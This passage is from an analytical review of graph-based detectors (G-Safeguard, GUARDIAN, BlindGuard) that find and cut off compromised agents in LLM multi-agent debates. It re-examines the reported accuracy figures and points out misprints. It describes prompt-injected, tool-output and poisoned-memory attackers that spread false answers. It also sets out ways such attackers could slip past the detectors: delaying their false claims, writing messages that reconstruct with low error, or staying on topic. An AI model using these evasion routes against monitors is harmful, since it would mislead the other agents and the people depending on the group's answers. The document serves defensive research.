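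The largest improvement came from DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star on CSQA. Without a defence, 74.37% of them were wrong after three rounds, compared with 29.06% with G-Safeguard. The rates for each round also show when the detector acted:

| | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.68 | 48.43 | 66.25 | 74.37 |
| G-Safeguard | 25.31 | 28.75 | 29.69 | 29.06 |

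The detector must have caught most attackers from their opening replies, before those replies could influence anyone, because the defended network reached 29% in round 1. If the first pruning had come only after the agents had read one another's messages, it would have reached about 48%, like the undefended network.

The attackers in this experiment argued for the wrong answer from their first message, so Wang and colleagues' caveat that detection can come too late for some agents mattered little. An attacker that answered honestly at first and changed its position later would give the detector less evidence, and the honest agents would have more reason to trust it.

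On CSQA with G-Safeguard, the share of wrong agents ended closest to its starting level for GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the training data, rising by an average of 0.7 points over the three rounds. It rose by less than two points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.5 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-70B also had the worst results without the defence. Wang and colleagues found that, in the denser topologies, the majority vote of these two models' agents on CSQA fell below 50% accuracy without it.

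### Misprinted differences

The main results table also prints the change G-Safeguard made to each rate, and some of these changes don't match the rates beside them. For GPT-4o-mini agents with poisoned memory in a chain, the rate fell from 18.13% to 9.95%, or 8.18 points, but Wang and colleagues print a fall of 33.58. That is the correct figure for the tool attack in the same row, so it was probably copied by mistake. For the same model on MMLU in a tree, the printed fall is 20.79 points, but the actual fall is 11.19. Arrows also mark two improvements on GSM8K as increases.

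The mistakes affect some of the paper's averages. Wang and colleagues report an average reduction of 16.27 points for poisoned memory, which matches the average of the printed differences, including the wrong one. Calculating it from the rates gives 15.0 points. Their average reduction of 20.01 points for chains and trees on MMLU should be 19.1. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion.

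A more important inconsistency is between two tables of results for DeepSeek-V3 agents under the tool attack in a chain. The main table lists 42.67% both with and without G-Safeguard, so the defence appears to have had no effect. The table of results by round lists 50.88% with G-Safeguard, which would mean the defence made things worse.

### Where it failed

According to the main table, G-Safeguard lowered the share of wrong agents in 90 of the 100 combinations, left it unchanged in two and raised it in eight. Six of the eight increases occurred under the tool attack, and four of those six were with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Protection was uneven across models. Each cell below gives the average share of wrong agents over the four topologies before discussion, after three rounds without a defence, and after three rounds with G-Safeguard.

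| Backbone model | Tool outputs: before / no defence / defended | Poisoned memory: before / no defence / defended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 / 38 / 4 | 9 / 16 / 10 |
| GPT-4o | 2 / 10 / 3 | 8 / 19 / 11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 46 / 69 / 55 | 11 / 45 / 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 / 20 / 27 | 12 / 44 / 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 / 52 / 36 | 10 / 36 / 14 |

G-Safeguard worked almost perfectly against the tool attack for GPT-4o-mini, but Claude 3.5 Haiku agents gave harmful replies more often with it. In a chain of Claude agents, 20.83% gave harmful replies after three rounds without G-Safeguard and 29.16% with it. These percentages fit 25 and 35 out of 120 replies, so the difference may be only ten replies. But the rate also rose by 3.5 to 8.3 percentage points in the tree, the star and the random graph, so chance is a less likely explanation.

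Wang and colleagues don't explain the increase. If the detector had only missed attackers, the network would have stayed as it was, so a real increase suggests that it also cut off honest agents. Attackers would then have supplied a larger share of the messages that the others read. The rates in the chain are consistent with this. Without the defence, the rate stayed at 20.83% from the first round to the third, as if the honest agents were holding their position, while with the defence it rose from 23.33% to 26.67% and then 29.16%. This explanation is a guess without figures on which agents the detector flagged.

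Claude networks with poisoned memory failed differently, with most of the damage coming in the last round. In the defended chain, the share of wrong agents rose from 13.45% to 14.62% in the first round, then to 18.72% in the second and 38.60% in the third. Pruning still helped, since the undefended chain reached 50.88%. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the defended chain would eventually have done as badly as the undefended one.

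### How well it recognised attackers

Wang and colleagues also report that, for poisoned memory, the detector's recognition accuracy was sometimes higher on LLaMA-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents than on the GPT-4o-mini agents that had supplied its training data. Accuracy was lower on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents, although most of those results still exceeded 75%.

The error rates after pruning don't follow this order. Claude agents had the highest of the five models, at 33%, while GPT-4o agents ended at 11%. The outcome depends on how persuasive the remaining attackers are, as well as on how well the detector recognises attackers. One missed attacker can keep a false claim in circulation even if the detector classifies every other agent correctly.

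If the 75% accuracy is measured per agent, the detector misclassifies two of every eight agents, only one fewer than if it flagged none.

Wang and colleagues also tested G-Safeguard on agents given different roles using CAMEL, a framework for role-playing agents. Recognition accuracy exceeded 80% on both CSQA and MMLU, which suggests that the detector can tolerate some variety in how honest agents write. They present this as evidence that G-Safeguard works in real applications, but the agents were still answering quiz questions, and the test didn't measure whether pruning protected the group's work.

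Miao and colleagues retrained and retested G-Safeguard on GPT-4o-mini networks and found AUROCs of 98% to 100% for altered instructions, tool outputs and PoisonRAG. For poisoned memory on CSQA questions, the AUROC was 94% to 96%. The original results on familiar attacks are therefore reproducible, at least when the test data closely resemble the training data.

In addition to the five original models, Miao and colleagues tested the defence with Qwen3-8B, a small model released in 2025. With altered instructions on CSQA, G-Safeguard reduced the share of agents that were wrong after three rounds from 75.3% to 21.0% in a random graph and from 68.3% to 18.7% in a tree. The defence therefore also helps a model that is easily misled.

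The detector may score so highly on CSQA and MMLU because attackers are told to persuade and honest agents to collaborate. The resulting difference in tone may be enough to identify an attacker without any information about its neighbours. Wang and colleagues didn't test a classifier that reads each agent's messages separately, so their results don't show how much the graph contributes to detection.

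*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) gives some evidence that G-Safeguard is useful more widely. It adapts the method to a very different system, a recommender in which both the users and the items are agents. The detector again used labelled attackers and removed their outgoing links, but it took its node features from the agents' memories. It reduced the contamination of user agents in every configuration tested.

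### From eight agents to eighty

A graph neural network applies the same learned functions to every agent and link, so it can run on a network of any size. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on networks of eight agents, then used it on networks of 20 to 80 agents without retraining. The next table gives the percentage of agents that were wrong.

| Agents | Before discussion: no defence / defended | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
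|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 / 0 | 25.93 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 / 0 | 26.66 | 3.04 |
| 50 | 0 / 0 | 23.00 | 3.50 |
| 65 | 9.62 / 6.92 | 50.77 | 11.54 |
| 80 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 22.81 | 2.19 |

The defence again kept the error rate within a few points of its starting level at every size. With 65 agents, it reduced the final rate by 39.23 points.

Wang and colleagues don't name the questions they gave the large networks. They describe the attack as prompt injection and say that the agents no longer debated but exchanged messages along their links. The questions can't be a typical sample from CSQA, because error rates were zero before discussion, whereas about a quarter of agents were wrong at the start on CSQA. They may instead be the questions used to test poisoned memory, since Miao and colleagues' undefended networks of 20 and 50 agents ended at similar error rates under that attack.

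Wang and colleagues also don't give the number of attackers in the large networks, but the percentages in their table suggest that it may have been a fifth of the agents. All the rates for 65 agents, including those for the first two rounds, are multiples of 1/260. If the rates exclude attackers, as in the small networks, this fits five questions answered by 52 honest agents, with 13 attackers. The rates for 50 agents fit five questions with 10 attackers, and nearly all those for 80 agents fit five questions with 16. If the rates include attackers, the same numbers fit four questions answered by all the agents.

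Either way, each network size probably involved only a few questions, so one difficult question could explain why the 65-agent network did so much worse than the others, both before and after discussion. The large and consistent gap between defended and undefended runs is still good evidence that the detector can work in bigger networks, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

A large network with a smaller share of attackers would be a harder test. The detector learned its probabilities from small networks in which attackers were common, and the same message is less likely to come from an attacker where attackers are rare. For example, if three of every eight agents in training were attackers and the detector gave an agent a 50% probability of being one, the correct probability for an agent with the same features would be about 6% in a network of 80 agents with three attackers. To avoid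 cutting off many honest agents, a defender would need to raise the threshold or retrain the detector on networks with a smaller share of attackers.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. Miao and colleagues estimate that the computation G-Safeguard's graph network needs grows in proportion to the number of agents and links. In a sparse network, ten times as many agents therefore need about ten times as much computation. In a fully connected network, computation grows faster because the number of links grows with the square of the number of agents.

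## Following errors through time by reconstructing the conversation (GUARDIAN)

G-Safeguard learns from labelled attackers, so someone has to stage attacks before it can be trained. In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025) avoid the need for labels by training a network to compress a debate and rebuild it from the compressed version. They then remove the agent that the network rebuilds least accurately. Because the method looks for unusual messages instead of a known attack, they also apply it to mistakes that honest agents make on their own.

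### A debate as a sequence of graphs

GUARDIAN represents each agent as a new node in every round, so four agents debating for three rounds produce 12 nodes. A link from agent A's node in round 1 to agent B's node in round 2 means that B read A's first reply before writing its second. If a false claim spreads, links connect the nodes that repeat it from one round to the next.

A node's features are an embedding of the agent's reply in that round, computed with BERT, an older language model. Each link is either present or absent and carries no text, whereas links in G-Safeguard do.

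The encoder first applies a two-layer graph neural network to each round, condensing every agent's features into a shorter list of numbers. It then uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to combine the results from all rounds so far into one short list for each agent in the latest round. One decoder uses these lists to rebuild the reply embeddings, and another uses them to estimate the probability of a link between each pair of agents.

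### Why a large error marks an anomaly

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two decoders' errors:

L_features = (1/n) × Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

L_links = −(1/n²) × Σ [ aᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − aᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ]

L_rec = α L_features + (1 − α) L_links

Here n is the number of agents, xᵢ is agent *i*'s embedding and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt version. aᵢⱼ is 1 if a link exists between agents *i* and *j* and 0 otherwise, pᵢⱼ is the estimated probability of that link, and α sets the balance between text and links. Each agent's errors serve as its anomaly score.

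Suppose two numbers describe each message, but the encoder can store only one number. In most messages the two are nearly equal, so the network learns to store their average and use it to rebuild both.

| Agent | Message | Kept | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| B | (3, 4) | 3.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.5 |
| C | (5, 4) | 4.5 | (4.5, 4.5) | 0.5 |
| D | (5, 1) | 3 | (3, 3) | 8 |

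D stands out although neither of its numbers is extreme. The combination is unusual, and the network has no room to store it.

The design comes from work on general graph data. PyGOD's *DOMINANT*, a library version of a 2019 detector, also has one encoder and separate decoders for features and links, and uses the decoders' errors as scores. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the design, which assumes that rebuilding acts like a low-pass filter, keeping broad patterns and removing unusual ones.

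### The information bottleneck

A compressed version that kept everything would let the decoder rebuild every message perfectly, an attacker's included. Zhou, Wang and Yang therefore add a penalty for keeping too much, known as an information bottleneck:

L_IB = I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the original features X and their compressed version Z, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Y is the outcome of the collaboration, and β sets the weight given to information about that outcome. The total loss is L_rec + λ L_IB, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

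The outcome disappears when Zhou, Wang and Yang simplify this formula. They approximate −I(Z; Y) by the reconstruction loss, so that, after rescaling, the total becomes

L_rec + γ I(X; Z), with γ = λ / (1 + λβ).

The remaining terms are the reconstruction error and a penalty for storing information. Neither depends on whether the group's answers are right. Accuracy was best with γ between 0.001 and 0.01.

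GUARDIAN also presents a theorem that the bottleneck limits how much information flows between agents and so prevents cascades of errors. The proof doesn't work as printed. It assumes that one agent's message shares no more information with another agent's message than with a compressed version of that second message, but compression can only lose information, so the inequality should run the other way. In any case, only removing an agent changes what the other agents read, and compressing the detector's copy of the conversation doesn't.

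### Training and removal, round by round

After each round, GUARDIAN merges the new graph with those from earlier rounds, leaving out the nodes of agents it has already removed, and trains the network a little further. It then scores the current agents. The general formula flags every agent that scores above a threshold, but in the experiments GUARDIAN removes only the agent with the highest score. That agent neither reads nor writes messages in later rounds.

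One of the printed cases is a puzzle about 35 marbles whose answer is 8. In round 1, two of the four agents answered 8, a third honest agent answered 6, and the attacker answered 5.95. GUARDIAN removed the attacker. In round 2, the third honest agent repeated its answer of 6, and GUARDIAN removed it too. The remaining two agents agreed on 8.

### Hallucinations, compromised agents and corrupted messages

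Zhou, Wang and Yang test three situations. In **hallucination amplification**, there is no attacker, but some agents make mistakes that others may adopt as they debate. In an **agent-targeted** attack, one random agent receives instructions in the first round to argue for a given answer in confident, authoritative language. In a **communication-targeted** attack, all the agents are honest, but an attacker alters every message sent to one of them between rounds 1 and 2.

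GUARDIAN's graph represents the corrupted messages poorly. Changing a message's text doesn't add or remove a link, and the node features come from what agents wrote, not what they received. GUARDIAN can therefore detect the attack only when the recipient repeats the false content in its next reply. It then removes the victim and doesn't identify the channel the attacker controls.

The hallucination test extends the method to unplanned errors, but only in quiz debates. Later benchmarks go further. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors still rely heavily on labels for such errors, and *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored a simplified adaptation of GUARDIAN on recorded agent runs.

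### Accuracy

The main experiments use four agents without separate roles, each connected to all the others. The questions come from MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics), FEVER (claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia) and Biographies (facts about computer scientists). Zhou, Wang and Yang sampled 100 questions from each set and ran three tests.

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for undefended debate, DyLAN and GUARDIAN, in that order. DyLAN is an existing framework that selects agents as the discussion proceeds and stops once they agree, but it has no attack detector.

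| Questions and backbone model | Hallucination | Compromised agent | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.5 / 56.3 / 57.2 | 42.2 / 55.2 / 57.3 | 37.2 / 52.6 / 60.1 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 80.1 / 83.3 / 84.9 | 70.2 / 80.1 / 81.5 | 78.2 / 81.2 / 83.7 |
| MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 / 78.3 / 82.3 | 68.5 / 78.1 / 80.8 | 75.7 / 78.5 / 79.1 |
| MATH, GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.6 / 40.8 / 56.2 | 32.3 / 43.6 / 52.2 | 31.1 / 41.3 / 53.9 |
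| MATH, GPT-4o | 52.3 / 76.4 / 78.5 | 45.2 / 70.3 / 72.1 | 51.1 / 76.3 / 78.4 |
| MATH, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3 / 75.6 / 79.2 | 48.4 / 71.1 / 73.5 | 52.4 / 74.2 / 75.2 |
| FEVER, GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.6 / 32.3 / 34.5 | 18.3 / 27.6 / 33.3 | 30.3 / 34.1 / 35.3 |
| FEVER, GPT-4o | 33.3 / 37.4 / 41.8 | 22.2 / 37.3 / 39.4 | 23.5 / 36.5 / 38.6 |
| FEVER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.1 / 37.2 / 39.2 | 24.3 / 36.5 / 37.8 | 25.6 / 37.9 / 39.3 |
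| Biographies, GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.5 / 93.1 / 95.6 | 40.5 / 82.1 / 88.4 | 54.8 / 94.1 / 94.9 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o | 94.6 / 96.5 / 97.5 | 91.3 / 93.2 / 93.7 | 55.6 / 94.2 / 96.5 |
| Biographies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 / 96.3 / 96.9 | 85.3 / 86.2 / 87.6 | 60.3 / 87.5 / 89.8 |

GUARDIAN has the highest accuracy of the three in all 36 comparisons. On average it is 16.9 percentage points above the undefended debate but only 3.1 above DyLAN, so DyLAN achieves most of the gain without any anomaly detection. The advantage over DyLAN averages 5.5 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 2 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper has no error bars. With 300 answers and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so a two-point gain in a single comparison is weak evidence that GUARDIAN is better, although its consistent lead across the table adds some support.

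Accuracy on FEVER is suspiciously low. Each claim has three possible labels, so guessing would score about 33% if the labels were equally common. The GPT-4o agents scored barely higher, even though they were given the evidence.

The dedicated defences GUARDIAN was compared with often did worse than no defence, so beating these versions of them is weak evidence for GUARDIAN. Two come from Huang and colleagues' study of faulty agents: Challenger, in which agents check each message for errors, and Inspector, in which an extra agent rewrites suspicious messages. With one compromised GPT-4o agent on MMLU, Challenger scored 45.2% and Inspector 38.6%, while the undefended debate scored 70.2%. SelfCheckGPT, which filters out answers that look hallucinated, scored 3.6% on FEVER with GPT-4o.

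Zhou, Wang and Yang also ran GUARDIAN on graphs of only the current round. The version with history did better in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and its average lead across all 36 was 1.2 points. Following errors through time therefore helps a little, but most of GUARDIAN's accuracy doesn't depend on it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the version without history did better on MMLU (57.2% to 52.5%) but worse on MATH and FEVER.

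Sparser links made little difference. On MATH with GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy was 52.2% when each agent was linked to 25% of the others, 56.1% at 50% and 57.3% at 75%.

### How often it removed the right agent

The paper reports an anomaly detection rate and a false discovery rate, the share of removed agents that were sound. Each cell gives the two rates in that order, as percentages, for four GPT-3.5-turbo agents.

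| Situation | MMLU | MATH | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 71.3 / 26.7 | 82.8 / 13.1 | 91.5 / 17.9 | 66.9 / 15.7 |
| Compromised agent | 84.0 / 22.2 | 85.9 / 8.3 | 92.6 / 20.5 | 72.3 / 13.2 |
| Corrupted messages | 72.2 / 30.7 | 76.7 / 18.4 | 94.7 / 28.6 | 70.7 / 19.7 |

On average, about one in five of the agents GUARDIAN removed was not faulty. Zhou, Wang and Yang argue that these mistakes do little harm, since the other agents can usually work without one member and GUARDIAN removes only one per round.

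The detection rate is another measure of precision, not recall. Each round scores 1 if the removed agent was anomalous and 0 if not, and the rate averages these scores with more weight on early rounds. Neither figure accounts for the anomalies that GUARDIAN missed. Without the weights, the two numbers in a cell would add up to 100. They add up to 123 for corrupted messages on FEVER, which suggests that early removals were mostly right and later ones often wrong. They add up to 83 for hallucinations on Biographies, which suggests the opposite pattern. This is worse because an early mistake affects more of the debate.

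These figures also lack a baseline. In the marble case, removing an honest agent counts as correct if its answer was wrong. If the figures were calculated the same way, removing agents at random would often score well on MATH, where GPT-3.5-turbo gets most problems wrong.

### Calls, rounds and larger groups

Zhou, Wang and Yang measure resource use mainly by the number of calls to the language model, one for each reply. The undefended debate takes 8 calls (two rounds of four agents) in the tests without corrupted messages and 12 in the tests with them. On Biographies, GUARDIAN takes 9, which fits three rounds with four, three and two agents. So in the tests without corrupted messages, it gets one more round than the undefended debate.

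On the other question sets, GUARDIAN averages between 3.2 and 6.5 calls. An average below four means that some debates ended before every agent had replied once, so much of the reduction in calls probably comes from stopping early when agents agree, as DyLAN does. DyLAN sometimes needs fewer calls than GUARDIAN. For example, with GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH and no attack, DyLAN needs 3.18 calls and GUARDIAN needs 5.89.

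Early stopping also makes the results for corrupted messages hard to interpret. The attack occurs between rounds 1 and 2, and Zhou, Wang and Yang specify at least three rounds. Yet GUARDIAN averages 3.36 calls on MMLU with GPT-4o and 3.30 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unless the counts leave something out, many of those debates ended before any agent could read a corrupted message. The Biographies runs are a better test because they used 9 calls. Under attack, undefended GPT-4o agents scored 55.6% on Biographies, compared with 96.5% for GUARDIAN and 94.2% for DyLAN.

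Running time follows a similar pattern. With corrupted messages and GPT-3.5-turbo, GUARDIAN took 18.9 seconds per question on MMLU, 45.2 on MATH and 17.1 on FEVER. The undefended debate took 29.3, 40.3 and 25.0 seconds, and Inspector took 76.8, 129.6 and 69.3. Scoring the graphs adds almost no time because they are so small.

The only test of group size used three to seven agents. The full version's accuracy stayed roughly level on three of the question sets, but on MATH it fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the accuracy of the version without history rose from 49.3% to 53.2%. With seven agents, the version without history used 15.3 calls and the full version used 6.8, so the full version may have done worse because its debates ended too soon.

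### What reconstruction takes for granted

A high error signals trouble only if most of the conversation is sound, because GUARDIAN has no other standard of truth. In a fully connected group, its score may even reduce to a distance from the group's average. If a round's graph links each agent to itself and to all the others, as the standard form of this network would, every agent receives the same average of all four embeddings. The decoder then reconstructs all four identically, so the agent whose embedding differs most from that reconstruction gets the highest score. The paper doesn't describe the links in enough detail to tell whether this happens.

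Another printed case shows the risk. Four agents had to find the centre of a cube from three of its corners. After round 1, only one had the right answer, (3, 2, 4). Two agreed on (2, 3, 4), and the fourth answered (2, 3, 6). GUARDIAN removed the fourth, the correct agent persuaded one of the other two, and the group ended up with the right answer. If GUARDIAN had removed the correct agent instead, no one would have been left to defend its answer.

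GUARDIAN also works only if errors are harder to reconstruct than honest variation. But an honest agent may write a very unusual message because it solved the problem by an unusual method, and an attacker can write an ordinary message with one false number. *Graph Evidential Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of reconstruction methods, because anomalies can imitate the features of normal nodes or interact with them often.

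Even a message far from all the others can escape detection. In the four-message example, a message of (20, 20) has an average of 20, so the network rebuilds it with zero error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that such cases exist for linear networks and show similar failures in non-linear ones. They worked with tables and images, so how often this happens with message embeddings is an open question. An attacker who knows the detector could still look for such messages.

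GUARDIAN also trains on the same conversation it checks, which is a further difficulty. Bouman and Heskes note that several earlier studies found that these networks easily learn to rebuild anomalies in their own training data. One attacker among four agents already writes a quarter of the messages, and the share of false content grows with every agent it persuades. Suppose three of the four agents in the example write (5, 1) and one honest agent still writes (2, 2). A network that keeps one number can learn to rebuild (5, 1) exactly, while the honest message gets an error of about 2.5, so GUARDIAN would remove the honest agent.

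Training on earlier rounds and earlier questions can reduce this effect, because the network learns from other conversations before the false claim spreads. But Zhou, Wang and Yang train a separate model for each question set, so they don't test whether the pattern of normal conversation a model learns on one task also applies to another.

Removing flagged agents from the training data helps when the detector is right. *DeNoise* (2025), a method for finding whole graphs that are unusual, similarly makes a first guess at which training examples are normal and gives those more influence. But a wrong guess makes the next guess harder. If GUARDIAN removes an honest agent in round 1, the attacker's share of the new messages rises from a quarter to a third, then to half after a second mistake.

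## Detecting attackers without labelled examples (BlindGuard, XG-Guard and GroupGuard)

GUARDIAN needs no labels, but it learns from the same conversations it checks, so an attacker's messages affect what it treats as normal. BlindGuard avoids this by training only on conversations without an attack, which a developer can record by running the network on ordinary tasks. These conversations contain no examples of attackers, so Miao and colleagues create artificial ones by adding random noise to honest agents' embeddings.

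### Artificial attackers made from noise

BlindGuard uses Sentence-BERT to turn each agent's reply into an embedding xᵢ. A small neural network then combines xᵢ with the average embedding of the agent's neighbours and the average embedding of the whole network to produce one representation zᵢ. The four-agent chain used the same three inputs.

During training, BlindGuard picks some agents at random and replaces their embeddings with

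x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α ‖xᵢ‖ · εᵢ / ‖εᵢ‖

Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers. Dividing it by its length ‖εᵢ‖ keeps its direction but sets its length to 1. Multiplying by ‖xᵢ‖, the length of the original embedding, then makes the noise proportional to that length. Miao and colleagues use α = 0.8 throughout, so the noise is 80% as long as the embedding.

Cosine similarity measures how much this noise changes a message. It is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any embedding, so with α = 0.8 the similarity between a message and its noisy version is about 1 / √(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78. With α = 0.03 it is above 0.999, so the artificial attackers are almost identical to honest agents. With α = 10 it is 0.10, so little of the message remains. Detection is worse at both extremes. For altered instructions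 on CSQA in a random graph, the AUROC was 52% with α = 0.03, 75% with 0.8 and 63% with 10. It changed little between 0.3 and 0.8.

Real attackers write fluent text on the same question as everyone else, so their messages don't resemble random noise. Miao and colleagues answer this objection by describing their artificial anomalies as "semantics-aware", but in their printed formula the noise has a uniformly random direction. More plausibly, the noise helps because it teaches the network to keep honest messages close together, so that other messages stand out.

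The training objective is a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for placing agents with the same label close together and agents with different labels far apart:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σⱼ log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / ( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ) ]

N is the number of agents, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between zᵢ and zⱼ. Pᵢ is the set of other agents with the same label as agent *i* (honest or noisy). The sum over *j* covers the agents in Pᵢ, and the sum over *k* covers the agents outside it. The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences.

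Suppose an honest agent has a similarity of 0.9 with its one honest partner and 0.3 with a noisy agent, and τ = 1. The fraction in square brackets is then 0.65, which adds 0.44 to the loss. If training lowers the similarity with the noisy agent to −0.5, the fraction rises to 0.80 and adds only 0.22.

The loss also pulls the noisy agents towards one another, because they share a label. This is a drawback at test time, since attackers that resemble one another are harder to detect with BlindGuard's score.

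### The anomaly score, with one attacker and with three

An agent's anomaly score is minus its average similarity to all the agents:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum includes the agent's similarity to itself, which is 1. Suppose that the similarity is 0.9 between any two honest agents or any two attackers, and 0.3 between an honest agent and an attacker.

| Network | Score of an honest agent | Score of an attacker | Gap |
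|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, one attacker | −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 5 = −0.80 | −(1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5 = −0.44 | 0.36 |
| Eight agents, three attackers | −(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.69 | −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.54 | 0.15 |
| Eight agents, four attackers | −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |

With these similarities, the gap is always 0.6 × (honest agents − attackers) / N. It shrinks as the number of attackers grows, reaches zero when they make up half the network, and then reverses, so that honest agents get the higher scores. Misled agents have the same effect as extra attackers if their messages come to resemble the attackers'. In the network of eight, three attackers and one such misled agent reduce the gap to zero, so the detector works best before the attackers have misled anyone.

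The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so if four agents share a mistake and the fifth is correct, the fifth scores −0.44, just as a lone attacker would. Miao and colleagues found related errors in a question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in homework. Honest agents that used an unusual format or made extra assumptions looked like outliers, while some attackers escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats.

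### How many attackers BlindGuard finds

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on the attacks and topologies from the G-Safeguard study, with GPT-4o-mini agents and three attackers. The next table gives its AUROC as a percentage. The last column gives the range for G-Safeguard, which learned from labelled examples of each attack.

| Attack and dataset | Chain | Tree | Star | Random | G-Safeguard |
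|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions, CSQA | 80.0 | 74.7 | 85.8 | 75.1 | 99–100 |
| Altered instructions, MMLU | 85.8 | 83.6 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 99 |
| Altered instructions, GSM8K | 69.3 | 59.6 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 98–99 |
| Tool outputs, InjecAgent | 86.2 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 98–100 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 81.8 | 76.9 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 99–100 |
| Poisoned memory, CSQA | 73.8 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 94–96 |

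BlindGuard's AUROC averages 79% and exceeds 80% in only 11 of the 24 results, although Miao and colleagues call it comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with AUROCs above 80%. It does worst on the mathematics problems, probably because a text-embedding model produces similar embeddings for right and wrong calculations.

These AUROCs probably don't measure how well BlindGuard ranks the agents. Every figure for BlindGuard and G-Safeguard equals 100 minus a multiple of 0.444, to within rounding, as we would expect if Miao and colleagues calculated the AUROC after flagging the top three of eight agents on each of 60 questions. If so, the share of attackers caught is 1 − (100 − AUROC) / 80. An AUROC of 80% would then mean that BlindGuard caught 75% of the attackers and cut off 15% of the honest agents, and 73.3% would mean that it caught two-thirds of the attackers. Flagging three agents at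 random would catch 37.5%.

BlindGuard prevented much of the damage despite these misses. The next table gives the percentage of agents that were wrong or harmful after three rounds, averaged over the four topologies.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions, CSQA | 41.9 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| Altered instructions, MMLU | 37.6 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
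| Altered instructions, GSM8K | 11.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Tool outputs, InjecAgent | 44.1 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 22.8 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Poisoned memory, CSQA | 24.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

BlindGuard achieved between two thirds and 85% of G-Safeguard's reduction, depending on the attack. A missed attacker does more harm when the other agents are easier to mislead. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard's AUROC was about as high with Qwen3-8B agents as with GPT-4o-mini agents. But with altered instructions on CSQA in a random graph, 46.0% of the Qwen3-8B agents were still wrong with BlindGuard, compared with 21.0% with G-Safeguard.

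The error rate can fall even when the detector flags the wrong agent. In one star network, BlindGuard flagged the hub, which was honest. An attacker on the edge had sent the hub a false claim, but cutting off the hub stopped the discussion and kept the claim from reaching the other agents.

Miao and colleagues also applied the same score directly to the Sentence-BERT embeddings, without training or information about links. For poisoned memory on CSQA, the average AUROC was 73%, compared with 75% for the full method. For altered instructions, the averages were 70% and 79%, although the untrained version did slightly better in the random graph. In these tests, BlindGuard therefore finds attackers mostly by comparing the agents' texts. Training and the graph help usefully against altered instructions but only a little against poisoned memory.

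### An attack type missing from the training data

Labels are less helpful when the attack changes. Miao and colleagues trained both detectors in the altered-instructions setting and tested them on poisoned memory, using CSQA questions in both cases.

| Topology | AUROC: G-Safeguard / BlindGuard | Wrong agents after three rounds: G-Safeguard / BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 59.6 / 73.3 | 19.0 / 9.0 |
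| Tree | 60.4 / 78.7 | 16.7 / 8.0 |
| Star | 64.0 / 75.6 | 10.7 / 7.3 |
| Random | 60.4 / 78.2 | 13.3 / 13.3 |

G-Safeguard's AUROC was 94% to 96% when its training data included the attack, so leaving the attack out lowered it by more than 30 points. By the conversion above, G-Safeguard then caught about half the attackers, compared with 67% to 73% for BlindGuard. BlindGuard's results are close to its usual ones, as expected, since its training data contain no attacks.

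This result comes from one pair of attacks on one set of questions, but a later study supports the finding about G-Safeguard. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competing detector that uses labels, and compares it with G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard on networks of newer GPT-5 models. The next table gives AUROCs for individual agents.

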